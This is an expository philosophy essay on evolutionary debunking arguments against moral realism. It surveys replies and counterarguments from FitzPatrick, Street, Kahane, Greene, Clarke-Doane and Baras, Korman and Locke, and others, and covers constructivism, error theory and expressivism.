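FitzPatrick argues that our ancestors had to make some evaluative judgements accurately. They needed to recognise good places to live and good hunting partners, and to realise that they ought not to eat the little brown mushrooms if they wanted to stay alive. He thinks people could have extended this ability to questions about how to live well in general. But the judgement about mushrooms is about how to achieve an end, staying alive, and people who got it wrong were poisoned. Moral reasoners also need to know which ends are worth having for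 their own sake, for example whether a stranger's survival is one of them, and getting that wrong did not harm people in a similar way.

FitzPatrick's comparison between ethics and philosophy is more persuasive. Street says that a capacity to grasp independent moral truths would have to be as specialised as the human eye, and so could hardly be a by-product of something else. FitzPatrick replies that people may instead apply their general reasoning to moral concepts, as they do to philosophical questions about what is possible or necessary. Experiments don't settle those questions either, so a sceptic who distrusts all reasoning that lacks an independent check would have to distrust much of philosophy, including some of the arguments for moral scepticism.

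### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried females, he wrote, would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought these people would still have a conscience but would feel bound to do very different things.

A sceptic can use the example of bees to argue that no evolved conscience is a guide to independent moral truth. If bees had a conscience, it would suit life in a hive, and it would seem as obviously right to them as ours, which suits the way humans live, seems to us.

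The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives FitzPatrick's reply that the sceptic has forgotten that the bees are rational. Many of them might accept the sacred duties without question, as many people accept the customs they grew up with. But the philosophers among them would ask whether they had good reason to do everything evolution had disposed them to do. They might wonder what good things bees could enjoy if they resisted some of their impulses. Bee morality would then become a mixture of inherited tendencies and rational judgement, and might overlap with ours.

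Suppose a bee philosopher argues that killing brothers is wrong because it makes them suffer. Her argument may persuade other bees because they already care about suffering, at least in some cases. Street can accept this, since the bees would be using one evolved value to criticise another. FitzPatrick needs the stronger claim that a bee who did not already care about her brothers' suffering could still come to recognise it as a reason to spare them. The example establishes neither this claim nor the sceptic's denial of it, since Darwin described what the bees would feel but not what they would conclude after centuries of argument.

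### Debunking some moral beliefs and keeping others

Some philosophers accept that evolution undermines many moral beliefs but think a few are unaffected. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a rational person would find two principles equally credible. Rational egoism is the principle that you should promote your own good. Universal benevolence is the principle that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's, so you should promote the good of all. Sidgwick could not resolve conflicts between the two, and called this problem the dualism of practical reason.

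De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to argue for universal benevolence over partiality. They argue that selection readily explains why people favour themselves, their families and their friends, which undermines the authority of these intuitions. It does not explain why anyone would think that a stranger on another continent matters just as much. They think people grasp this truth through reason, which evolved because it was useful in general. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, reports that Sidgwick had already answered Darwin in a similar way. Sidgwick thought Darwin's example of the bees might cast doubt on common-sense moral rules, but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence.

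FitzPatrick objects that one can easily invent an evolutionary history for impartial concern too. Early humans lived in small groups and met few outsiders, so they seldom wasted help on people who would not return it. Selection might therefore have given them a simple tendency to sympathise with whoever was nearby. Concern for distant strangers could be the same tendency misfiring in a larger world, with philosophers making it more consistent. This history is speculative, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer count a merely plausible evolutionary explanation against partial intuitions, so by their own standard it should count against impartial ones. They could reply that reasoning has also revealed good grounds for impartiality, but a mother could say the same about her special duties to her child. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*,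 likewise argues that benevolence is as open to debunking as prudence.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, raises a problem that remains even if evolution cannot explain impartial concern. Universal benevolence requires counting everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. Utilitarians usually say that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If such an explanation undermines partiality, it should also undermine the belief that suffering is bad. Utilitarians would then be left with ideals of the good life that selection does not obviously explain, such as ascetic contemplation.

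De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution can explain every theory of what is good for people, this gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another, so the debate among these theories is unchanged. Kahane disagrees. He compares this to the case of cult members who argue about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume the argument.

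Kahane considers four other ways to save the belief that suffering is bad and finds that each would also help a defender of partiality.

| Reply | Why it also helps partiality |
|---|---|
| Evolution does not explain the belief. | It explains this belief at least as well as it explains partiality. |
| Reason independently confirms the belief. | Many people think that reason also confirms special duties to family. |
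| We may rely on the belief when we explain how evolution led us to it. | People may then rely on their convictions about family too. |
| Moral truth depends on our attitudes, so the belief's evolutionary origin is harmless. | The origin of partiality is then harmless too, and most people's attitudes are partial. |

Kahane's argument is strong because it grants his opponents nearly everything they say about evolution, but it does not show that partiality is justified. He advises utilitarians to defend their view in other ways, and Crisp does so. Crisp thinks that egoists and defenders of family duties can claim self-evidence just as utilitarians can, but he now leans towards the utilitarian side. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants would throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first group strikes him as less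 rational. The comparison depends little on evolution. Crisp also thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement, including about conclusions like his own.

### Greene's trolleys

The psychologist Joshua Greene uses brain imaging to make a selective argument against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better consequences than the alternatives. In one well-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people think it is permissible to flip the switch but not to push the man.

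Greene thinks that people respond differently to pushing someone off a bridge than to flipping a switch because pushing is "up close and personal". Thinking about the bridge tends to activate brain areas associated with emotion and social life, while thinking about the switch activates areas associated with reasoning. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved an emotional alarm that restrained violence within their groups, and that deontologists have since rationalised it. He thinks that the judgements of consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, more often come from real reasoning. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene calls the argument speculative but thinks that it may cast doubt on deontology.

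The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to test Greene's explanation that people object to pushing the man off the bridge because the harm is personal. In a changed version of the case, you flip a switch that works a lever, and the lever knocks him off. The harm is now no more personal than in the case of the side track. If people still object, the personal nature of the harm cannot explain their judgement. They may be responding to the difference between redirecting a threat and using a man's body to stop it, which deontologists consider important. If people stop objecting, this would support Greene. If only some of them change their minds, both explanations may be partly right.

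Even a result in Greene's favour would not settle whether pushing the man is wrong. Greene would also need the premise that it makes no moral difference whether a killing is up close. Most people would probably accept this, but brain scans cannot support a moral premise. A strong emotion does not show that a judgement is mistaken either, since people would also react strongly to a real violation of someone's rights. And the consequentialist's judgement starts from the belief that deaths are bad, which also has an evolutionary explanation.

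Selective debunking is more convincing when there are other grounds for doubting a belief. People who condemned interracial marriage gave reasons that did not survive scrutiny, and racial prejudice explains well why they believed those reasons. This explanation strengthens an already strong case against their belief.

### Moral progress as evidence

Huemer thinks that history supports moral realism. Over the past few centuries, many societies have moved towards liberal values, for example by abolishing slavery and giving women more rights. Huemer takes this trend as evidence that people have been discovering moral truths. If he is right, history might provide some of the independent support that moral reasoning seems to lack.

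Philip Kitcher attributes moral progress to social and cultural changes, and McKay describes how such changes could spread liberal beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. A society that judges people by competence rather than race or class, and gives everyone access to education and property, is likely to become richer, and others may then copy it. But the same process can spread beliefs that liberals reject. Groups that forbid contraception may have more children to raise in their beliefs, and groups that think they have a duty to impose their way of life on others may conquer their neighbours. McKay adds that liberal beliefs about women do not spread easily in many parts of the world, even among people who think carefully about morality.

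Economic advantage may better explain why abolitionists succeeded than why they began. Many of them campaigned because they thought slavery was unjust, not because they expected abolition to make their country richer, so their arguments belong in the history. But those arguments could have persuaded people without revealing any attitude-independent truth. People who already believed that it was wrong to harm the innocent could have come to see that they had no good reason to exclude slaves. This would have made their beliefs more consistent, which an anti-realist could also call progress.

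## When learning a belief's origin should make us give it up

Debunkers need a general principle about justification to get from "selection caused this belief" to "this belief is unjustified", and the principle must not undermine beliefs that nobody seriously doubts. Suppose a woman sees a glass of water and believes that it is there. She also believes that parents should feed their children. The principle must imply that learning the history of both beliefs threatens only her belief about parents.

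A belief isn't unjustified simply because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. Schechter once browsed the internet out of boredom and formed several new beliefs about the red-spotted newt. His boredom had nothing to do with whether those beliefs were true, but they were still justified. We might make an exception for causes that lead people to new evidence, but a cause can also lead someone to gather evidence in a biased way. Schechter suspects that there is no correct principle about irrelevant causes.

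### Would we have believed it anyway?

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, add that we must hold fixed the method the person used to form it. In an example they borrow from Robert Nozick, a grandmother sees that her grandson looks healthy. Had he been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was well, so she would still have believed he was healthy. But she would then have relied on their word instead of her eyes, so this does not make the belief she formed by looking insensitive.

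The woman's belief about the water is sensitive, because if the glass had been empty, it would have looked empty. If she learned that someone had given her a drug that makes people hallucinate glasses of water, she would have reason to think her belief was insensitive, and she should doubt it.

Joyce applied a similar test to morality as a whole. He imagined a world without moral requirements and argued that natural selection would still have led people there to believe in them. Clarke-Doane and Baras object that perception fails a test this broad too. If there were no physical objects and something else gave us the same experiences, we would still believe there were glasses of water. Perception does well only if we test one belief at a time.

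Many moral beliefs also do well when we test them one at a time. Suppose the woman thinks her neighbour wronged his son by letting him go hungry. If the neighbour had not wronged his son, this would presumably have been because he had fed him, and then she would not have believed that he had wronged him.

But this reasoning assumes that letting one's child go hungry is wrong, which is the principle a debunker wants to test. Most realists think basic moral principles are necessary truths, which could not have been false. On the standard theory of conditionals, "if the principle were false, people would not believe it" is true if people do not believe the principle in the most similar possible situations where it is false. If there are no such situations, the conditional is automatically true. So any belief in a necessary truth is sensitive, however the person came to hold it.

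Sensitivity is useless as a test if beliefs can pass it this easily. Korman and Locke imagine Lois, who has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She then watches a video of a hypnotist flipping a coin to decide whether to give her this intuition or the opposite one. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so her belief is automatically sensitive, but she should obviously still give it up.

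One way to repair the test is to reject the standard theory that all *counterpossibles*, conditionals about impossible situations, are true. "If seven were divisible by three, seven children could form three equal teams" seems true, but "If seven were divisible by three, cats would bark" seems false. If some counterpossibles are false, we can sensibly ask what people would have believed if parents had had no duty to feed their children. They would probably have believed in the duty anyway, since the belief would have been just as useful.

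Another repair relies on what we can coherently suppose, whether or not it is metaphysically possible. We can suppose without contradiction that nobody has a duty to feed their children, unless that duty follows from the meaning of moral words. On that supposition, we would still expect people to believe in the duty. Philosophers like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who think some moral principles are conceptual truths, can block this version for those principles.

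Both repairs make the moral belief insensitive, but they make other beliefs insensitive too. Suppose a certain kind of brain activity necessarily involves pain. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that if, impossibly, such links between brains and experience had been different, our beliefs about them would have been the same. They conclude that this kind of insensitivity cannot undermine moral beliefs without leading to a very general scepticism.

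Insensitivity is not always a problem, even in ordinary cases. The woman in the kitchen may also believe that she is not mistaken about the water. She would still believe this if she were mistaken, so the belief is insensitive, but she has no reason to give it up. Korman and Locke argue for the same point with a similar example about a man's new shoes.

### Could we easily have been wrong?

A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have been wrong about the matter using the same method. The belief about the water is safe if the light is good and the woman's eyes work normally. Clarke-Doane and Baras extend the condition to similar questions. Suppose someone calculates tips with a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for a bill of $9.98. She could not easily have got this sum wrong, but the rule would give wrong answers for similar bills, so her belief is unsafe.

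Clarke-Doane argues that basic moral beliefs are safe if they are true. Applied to feeding children, the argument runs:

1. We could easily have been wrong only if the moral truth could easily have been different or we could easily have believed something different.
2. Basic moral truths are necessary, so they could not have been different.
3. Selection made it more or less inevitable that people would believe that parents should feed their children, so we could not easily have believed the opposite.
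4. So if this belief is true, it is safe.

Debunkers can hardly object to the third step, since many of them say that evolution was bound to give us such beliefs whether or not they were true. On this argument, a belief is safer the more firmly evolution fixed it.

The third step is plausible for beliefs about feeding children but much less so for beliefs about outsiders, slavery or the position of women, which vary with culture and circumstances. The philosophers Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that cultural selection could easily have produced different moral systems. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that we have reason to doubt the safety of our beliefs if their history could easily have gone differently. But that reason would remain even if moral facts had played some part in the history.

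### Must a defeater threaten safety or sensitivity?

Evidence can remove a belief's justification in two ways. It can *rebut* the belief by indicating that it is false, as when the woman picks up the glass and finds it empty. Or it can *undermine* the belief without indicating that it is false, as when she learns about the drug. Debunkers claim that evolution undermines moral beliefs.

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend Modal Security, the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. The principle fits examples like Joyce's Napoleon pill, if you could easily have swallowed the pill that produces the opposite belief. But learning that moral facts play no part in explaining our moral beliefs does not suggest that either the facts or the beliefs could easily have been different. If the principle is right, that discovery alone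 cannot undermine moral beliefs.

The principle does not imply that every reason to doubt a belief's safety undermines the belief. Suppose you learn that a mad scientist rolled a die, planning to put your brain in a vat unless it landed on six, and that it did land on six. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but you know that you were lucky, so you can keep believing that you have them.

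Critics have looked for beliefs that seem both safe and sensitive but that we should give up after learning their origin. In one case, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime and learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. His beliefs about them seem safe and sensitive because those numbers are necessarily prime and the stuck computer would have called any number prime. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that Jan could easily have entered other numbers and formed false beliefs about them, so his method was unsafe.

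Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, give a harder case. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he thinks a mathematician told him that someone had proved it. In fact, he heard this from a society of Fermat's descendants who know nothing about mathematics and want to profit from the theorem's fame. They had chosen Fred as a target, and they always reach their targets. The theorem could not have been false, and Fred could not easily have avoided hearing that it was true. If he learns where his belief came from and has no other grounds for it, he should still give it up.

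A defender of Modal Security can say that Fred's method was to trust people with ulterior motives, which is unsafe. But a debunker can reply that our method in ethics is to trust instincts that evolved because they were useful, and that this is unsafe too. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that we can always describe the method so that moral beliefs count as unsafe, but add that we can also describe it so that they count as safe if true. Since nobody has a settled way of choosing between these descriptions, Modal Security is less useful against debunkers than it first appears.

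In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke raise a more serious objection. Our reason for thinking the belief about feeding children is safe depends on a moral belief, that parents should feed their children in any situation that could easily have arisen. If learning about evolution undermines our moral beliefs, it undermines that one too, along with our reason for thinking any of them are safe.

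Clarke-Doane and Baras could block this by requiring that undermining evidence show that a belief is actually unsafe or insensitive, but that would be too strict. Suppose Wanda believes that worms are insects because Abe told her so, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. She then learns that Ben is unreliable. This gives her no reason to think that Abe is unreliable, but she should stop believing him about worms.

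Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a case like this. They revised their principle so that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that this is what a debunker thinks evidence about evolution does to moral beliefs. Their objection means that someone who accepts the revised principle can still be a debunker, though it does not prove that the debunker is right.

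### When the match has no explanation

Korman and Locke explain Fred's mistake more simply, by saying that nothing connects his belief to the mathematical facts in the right way. Under the rule that replaced their original one, a person should give up a belief unless she is entitled to think that her reasons for it both help explain it and support it. Someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow passes this test, because past sunrises explain her belief and support it. The woman in the kitchen also passes, since she believes there is water because she can see it.

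Her belief about feeding children is harder to assess. Her reason may be that children starve without food, but a moral principle is needed to connect that fact to her belief. Korman and Locke do not count a fact as support if it needs a substantive further assumption of this kind. By their standard, she needs an account of how she came to accept the principle, and that account must show that the principle is more than a useful instinct.

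*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* (2023) objects that their view wrongly makes it irrational to believe that the world contains relatively few facts, and proposes another explanatory principle in its place.

In *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, Bhogal argues that if realism is true, the match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth is a big coincidence, and that we have reason to reject theories that imply big coincidences. He concludes that we have reason to give up either realism or the claim that our beliefs match the truth. His argument does not rely on principles about justification.

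For Bhogal, a coincidence is a striking match between things that are disconnected in some important sense. Defenders of third-factor accounts say that survival connects moral beliefs to moral truths, but Bhogal replies that a common cause does not always remove a coincidence. Suppose a boy throws two balls into the air. They collide and fly onto different balconies, where each hits a piano and plays a high A. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that the notes are the same.

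Bhogal also gives an example from physics. The faint radiation that fills the universe has almost exactly the same temperature everywhere. According to Big Bang theories without very rapid early expansion, some regions of the universe could never have affected one another. The early state of the universe would still explain all their temperatures, but physicists found the match suspicious enough to count it against those theories.

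These examples show that realists need more than a common cause, but some common causes clearly remove a coincidence. Low air pressure explains why falling barometers regularly accompany storms. A defender of Enoch's account can say that survival is more like air pressure than like the collision because it explains many matches at once, though this still leaves the single piece of luck that Enoch concedes.

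Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, doubts that an unexplained match between moral belief and moral truth is a defeater. Non-naturalists also have trouble explaining why two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This is a weakness in their theory of what moral facts are, but nobody concludes from it that we do not know that cruelty is wrong. Lutz thinks the unexplained match is a weakness of the same kind. To show that it threatens moral knowledge, debunkers would need to show that knowledge requires a suitable connection to the facts. He thinks knowledge does require one, and that non-natural moral facts cannot supply it.

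If the match is only a problem for non-naturalism, the woman in the kitchen can solve it by giving up that theory and go on believing that parents should feed their children. If the match is a defeater for that belief, she should stop holding it for as long as she remains a non-naturalist. Street's argument requires only that the match be a problem for non-naturalism.

### The forbidden zones

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, uses a different principle. He thinks that we should give up a set of beliefs if independent evidence suggests that the ability that produced them is unreliable. His argument has four premises:

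1. We have good reason to think that selection favoured our moral sense mainly for something other than producing true beliefs, namely cooperation.
2. If realism is true, this is evidence that our moral sense is unreliable, unless some less doubtful ability confirms what it tells us.
3. No such ability does.
4. If independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.

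Koon says vision is different because our ancestors benefited from seeing accurately where food and predators were. His argument therefore does not undermine the belief about the water.

To show that evolutionary history can undermine a belief, Koon imagines aliens very like us who feel obliged to stay out of certain forests. Their philosophers argue over whether to minimise the total time spent there or to weigh the duty to stay out against other duties. Scientists from Earth discover that the forests once contained radioactive thorium, which caused mutations in the aliens' reproductive cells. Selection favoured aliens who kept away, and their descendants experience the inherited aversion as a moral demand. The thorium has long since decayed into lead. Koon thinks, very plausibly, that the aliens should now stop believing that the forests are forbidden.

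The case is a good answer to the claim that evolutionary history can never undermine a belief. But it may seem so clear partly because readers already think walking in a forest is not wrong. The aliens also cannot say why the forests are forbidden, whereas a parent can point to what hunger does to a child. Koon could answer that the parent relies on an evolved moral sense to see hunger as a reason. He would then face Vavova's objection that nobody can tell, without moral assumptions, whether selection made our moral beliefs less accurate.

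### Does the argument also undermine mathematics?

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds debunking arguments about many subjects besides morality, including colour, causation, logic, religion and time. Mathematics is an especially awkward comparison for debunkers, because few of them want to give up arithmetic.

Paul Benacerraf raised the problem in 1973, when many philosophers thought that knowing a fact requires a causal connection to it. If numbers are abstract objects, they cause nothing, so it seems nobody could know anything about them. Benacerraf regarded this as a puzzle and did not conclude that mathematical knowledge is impossible. Lutz explains that the causal theory soon had trouble accounting for knowledge of the future. Its original defender, Alvin Goldman, answered that it is enough for the belief and the fact to share a cause. He also exempted knowledge that does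 not come from experience, which would presumably include mathematics and basic moral principles.

In 1989, the philosopher Hartry Field restated the problem without the causal theory. Realists hold that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and this needs an explanation. Field compared realists to someone who claims that their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly always true, though nothing connects those beliefs to what happens there. Non-naturalists face a very similar challenge about morality.

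One proposed difference is that our ancestors needed true beliefs about numbers, as when three lions entered a thicket and two came out. Clarke-Doane has argued that this does not show that they needed truths about *numbers*. Their safety depended on whether a lion was still in the thicket, and we can state that using only "a lion", "another lion" and so on. They would have been in the same danger if abstract numbers did not exist.

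Field asks why mathematical beliefs are reliable, not whether anyone is justified in holding them, so Harman's point that science relies on mathematics does not answer him.

A better way to separate the two subjects starts with geometry. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. This is false in other consistent geometries, and mathematicians study all these geometries, Euclid's included, as descriptions of different structures. Some philosophers think the same holds throughout mathematics, so that every consistent theory correctly describes some part of mathematical reality. If so, people who start from different axioms can all be right, and we did not need much luck to end up with true beliefs. We would still have to explain how people recognise which theories are consistent.

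Schechter describes a similar view of morality, on which there are a vast number of properties resembling rightness and wrongness. A society that thought it wrong to cause pointless suffering, except on Tuesdays, would then be correct about its own version of wrongness. This view would explain why our moral beliefs are true, but accepting it would mean giving up the idea that some moral codes are better than others, which most realists want to keep. It also does not help anyone decide what to do, because a parent must still either feed a child or not, whereas a geometer can study two kinds of space without choosing between them.

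This is a real difference, but it separates morality only from mathematics as pluralists understand it. Someone who thinks there is a single correct theory of sets, for example, still has to explain how mathematicians could have found it.

### Reasons for belief

Street extended her argument to reasons for belief in 2009. The fact that a glass looks full is a reason to believe that there is water in it. Selection favoured creatures who treated appearances this way, because appearances usually indicated where water was. This link between appearances and water is enough to explain why the tendency was useful, without an attitude-independent truth that people *ought* to believe what the evidence supports. Street concludes that realism about reasons for belief faces her dilemma too.

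Some realists use this extension against debunkers in a companions-in-guilt argument. Debunkers say that people ought to give up beliefs with a certain kind of history. This is itself a claim about what people ought to believe, and it relies on evolved ways of thinking about evidence. If evolution undermines all such normative claims, it also undermines the debunkers' principle. Koon (2023) sets out to answer this objection and one other in *Recalibrating evolutionary debunking*.

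Debunkers can try to separate the two kinds of reason by appealing to truth. Evidence for a belief is roughly whatever makes it more likely to be true, and we can often check whether something does. The woman can pick up glasses that look full to test whether they contain water, but she has no similar way to check whether a child's hunger is a reason to feed the child. However, the test shows only that appearances are a good guide to whether there is water. A realist about reasons for belief thinks it is a further fact that she ought to follow a good guide, and the test does not establish that fact.

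Street can accept the comparison because she thinks moral reasons and reasons for belief both depend on our attitudes. She can still use the debunking argument against realists, because they already accept the standards of evidence it relies on. The comparison is a bigger problem for Joyce, who wants to suspend moral belief while continuing to say what the evidence supports. He must either identify a difference between moral reasons and reasons for belief that explains why evolution threatens only moral reasons, or give an account of evidence on which "you ought to believe this" states no attitude-independent normative fact.

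## What anti-realists say about evolved values

Nearly everyone thinks breaking a bone is bad, and natural selection would have favoured this belief whether or not it was true. Realists therefore have to explain why the belief is true as well as useful. Anti-realists hope to avoid this task. Constructivists say our evolved attitudes help make such beliefs true, error theorists say moral beliefs are never true, and expressivists say moral judgements are not attempts to describe independent facts. Each of these views conflicts with something most people believe about morality.

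### Truth from an agent's own standpoint

Street is a constructivist. On her view, a person has a reason to do something if their judgement that they have one would survive scrutiny in light of everything else they value. Selection led people to judge that broken bones are bad, and this judgement is true because it fits with nearly everything else they care about. Evolution supplied the values that people start from, and nobody had to track independent moral truths. Street says that nothing was valuable before life began, and that creatures started to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive.

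Her view is called Humean constructivism because it lets the content of a person's reasons depend on whatever that person happens to value. Kantian constructivists think that some values follow simply from being an agent.

People can still be mistaken about their reasons on this view. In one of Street's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chilli in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She does not know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the deeper judgement determines what Beth has reason to do, and that its depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. If Beth cares more deeply about her life than about her lunch, she is wrong to think that she should eat the chilli. Similarly, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve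 worse treatment is mistaken if he would drop this judgement after thinking through the rest of his values.

Street complains that realists can test their evolved values only against other evolved values. This is no problem for constructivists, who think that passing such a test is what makes a value judgement correct.

The drawback of this view is that a person whose values all fit together cannot be wrong about them as a whole. If intelligent lions reflected for as long as they liked and still judged that they should kill a rival's cubs, they would have reason to do so. A human sadist whose values were perfectly coherent would likewise have reason to torture people.

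### Berker's objection

Street thinks that constructivism escapes the Darwinian dilemma and realism does not. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that it is equally a problem for both.

Suppose a mother judges that she has reason to feed her son. On Street's view, this judgement more or less makes itself true, as long as it does not conflict with anything she values more deeply. But her judgement that her neighbour has reason to feed his son is true only if it follows from the *neighbour's* values, so her own thinking cannot make it true. The explanation of why she is right about her own current reasons therefore does not explain why she is right about his, or about what she had reason to do ten years ago if her values were different then.

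Street could say that evolution gave the two neighbours similar values. Berker answers that people disagree too much for this reply to work in general. The reply also would not explain how we know about the reasons of creatures with a different evolutionary history, including the imaginary ones in Street's own arguments.

The mother might instead reason from Street's theory. If she knows that people's reasons depend on their values, she can find out what her neighbour values and work out what he has reason to do. But a realist can reason in the same way. If he knows that people have reason to relieve suffering, he can find out who is suffering and work out what others have reason to do about it. Both need to know a principle that connects ordinary facts with reasons, whether or not those facts are about anyone's attitudes.

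Street objects that evolution has influenced the realist's belief in his principle. Berker therefore asks how Street knows her own anti-realist principle. She answers that accepting it doesn't require any particular values, so an alien investigator with values completely unlike ours could become an anti-realist by considering the same arguments.

Berker doubts this, partly because of cases like Beth's. To settle that case, Street has to assume that deeper values defeat shallower ones. She also has to say how strength and centrality combine, and whether several shallow values could together defeat a deep one. People could disagree about all of this without misunderstanding the word "reason". Suppose an alien were more certain that nobody has reason to torture for fun than of any other claim about reasons. That alien would not be committed to Street's theory.

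Berker also questions the inference from what Beth must *think* she has reason to do to what she does have reason to do. Suppose Beth judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get rich, and he can do so only by robbing a bank. She must then think he has some reason to rob one, but it does not follow that he does. Berker does not think the conclusion automatically follows when Beth's judgements are about herself either.

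This is a good reply to Street, although it does not refute constructivism. She might say that she assumes only one principle without argument, while realists need many. But Enoch's account also starts from a single claim, that survival is at least somewhat good. Constructivism does avoid positing irreducible moral facts, but that was an attraction of the view before anyone argued from natural selection.

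### Morality as a useful fiction

Error theorists do not have to explain why evolved beliefs match moral truths, because they think there are no such truths. Evolution may explain why people believe that parents should care for their children, but according to error theorists, neither that belief nor the belief that torture is wrong is true.

Joyce has defended both this view and agnosticism about moral facts, but he doesn't think people should stop talking about right and wrong. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he proposes that they treat morality as a fiction, a view called fictionalism. Someone trying to get fit, for example, might tell himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups every day. He knows that occasionally stopping a little short would do no harm. But if he thinks about that while exercising, he will soon be doing far fewer, so it is better not to question the rule. Joyce thinks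 that the thought "I must not cheat" can protect people from temptation in a similar way, and that selection favoured moral judgement because of this benefit. Someone who uses the thought this way need not be deceiving himself, since he would admit in a philosophy seminar that no such requirement exists.

A moral fiction may fail when it is most needed. A fisherman who wants to keep the whole catch has a strong motive to remember that his duty to share is invented. Joyce can point out that novels move people to tears, so a thought can affect someone who does not believe it. Whether such a thought can also stop the fisherman from keeping all the fish is an empirical question. Jonas Olson, who also defends error theory, recommends that people keep genuine moral beliefs instead of pretending.

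Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, raises a logical problem for Olson. Olson has to deny that torturing for fun is always impermissible. By ordinary logic, this seems to imply that it is sometimes permissible, which is also a moral claim, and a much worse one. An error theorist could reply that an act may be neither impermissible nor permissible. In a place with no legal system, nothing is illegal, but no law permits anything either. This reply avoids the contradiction by using "permissible" to mean more than "not prohibited".

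### Expressivism and quasi-realism

Expressivists connect moral judgement with action more directly. Allan Gibbard thinks that judging that one ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. Simon Blackburn thinks moral judgements express practical attitudes, such as approval and disapproval. Both views fit Street's account of evolution well. As she notes, Blackburn thinks the function of an evaluative attitude is to lead from features of a situation to a reaction, and Gibbard thinks normative judgements evolved to govern actions, beliefs and emotions. A plan to feed one's children does not have to match any moral fact, so learning that selection encouraged it gives no reason to think it inaccurate.

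Expressivism also readily explains motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in a rational agent. But it has difficulty with sentences in which people use moral words without expressing the attitude those words are supposed to express. Someone who says "If eating meat is wrong, Tom should not serve chicken" may have no objection to eating meat. Expressivists have to explain what "eating meat is wrong" means in that sentence, a challenge known as the Frege-Geach problem. Williamson points out that standard theories of meaning already handle such sentences in terms of the conditions under which their parts are true, and he criticizes expressivists who lack a worked-out alternative. Gibbard offers one, on which a sentence rules out certain combinations of facts and plans.

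Early expressivists such as Ayer said that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Blackburn's project, which he calls quasi-realism, aims to preserve more of ordinary moral talk by showing that expressivists can say nearly everything realists say. For example, "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" sounds realist. Blackburn takes it to express disapproval of kicking dogs, including in an imagined situation where everyone, the speaker included, approves of it. Gibbard takes it to express a plan for that situation.

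Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists face her dilemma again. Once they say that some moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, she can ask how evolution's influence on our attitudes is related to those truths. They cannot avoid the question by saying that talk of independence only expresses attitudes, because she can then ask, in the same terms, why evolution would have led them to disapprove of the right things.

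Blackburn replies that we should consider our values one at a time, from within our own moral outlook. He is almost certain that happiness is better than misery. Evolution helped make him value happiness over misery, so in this case it pushed him towards the truth. He can admit that he may be wrong about particular moral questions without supposing that all moral truth might be unknowable, just as people can admit that they sometimes see optical illusions without doubting that there is an external world.

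Street thinks this comparison fails, because we can explain why our ancestors benefited from seeing logs and tables accurately, but not why they would have benefited from having accurate values. Gibbard concedes that we have no such explanation for moral truths, but says we can know them without one. It is not clear why moral truths should be exempt from needing an explanation, except that this would rescue his view.

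Blackburn also argues that Street's objection applies to her own theory, since she too allows that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do. But on her theory, the rest of a person's values determine what that person has reason to do, so this is a much more limited kind of independence.

Blackburn's reply is close to Enoch's. Both trust some evolved values when they assess what evolution has done to the rest, and the intelligent lions could do the same. Expressivists need this reply only if they claim that moral truths are independent of attitudes. Quasi-realists do claim this, which lets them speak as realists do but also leaves them with some of the realist's problem.

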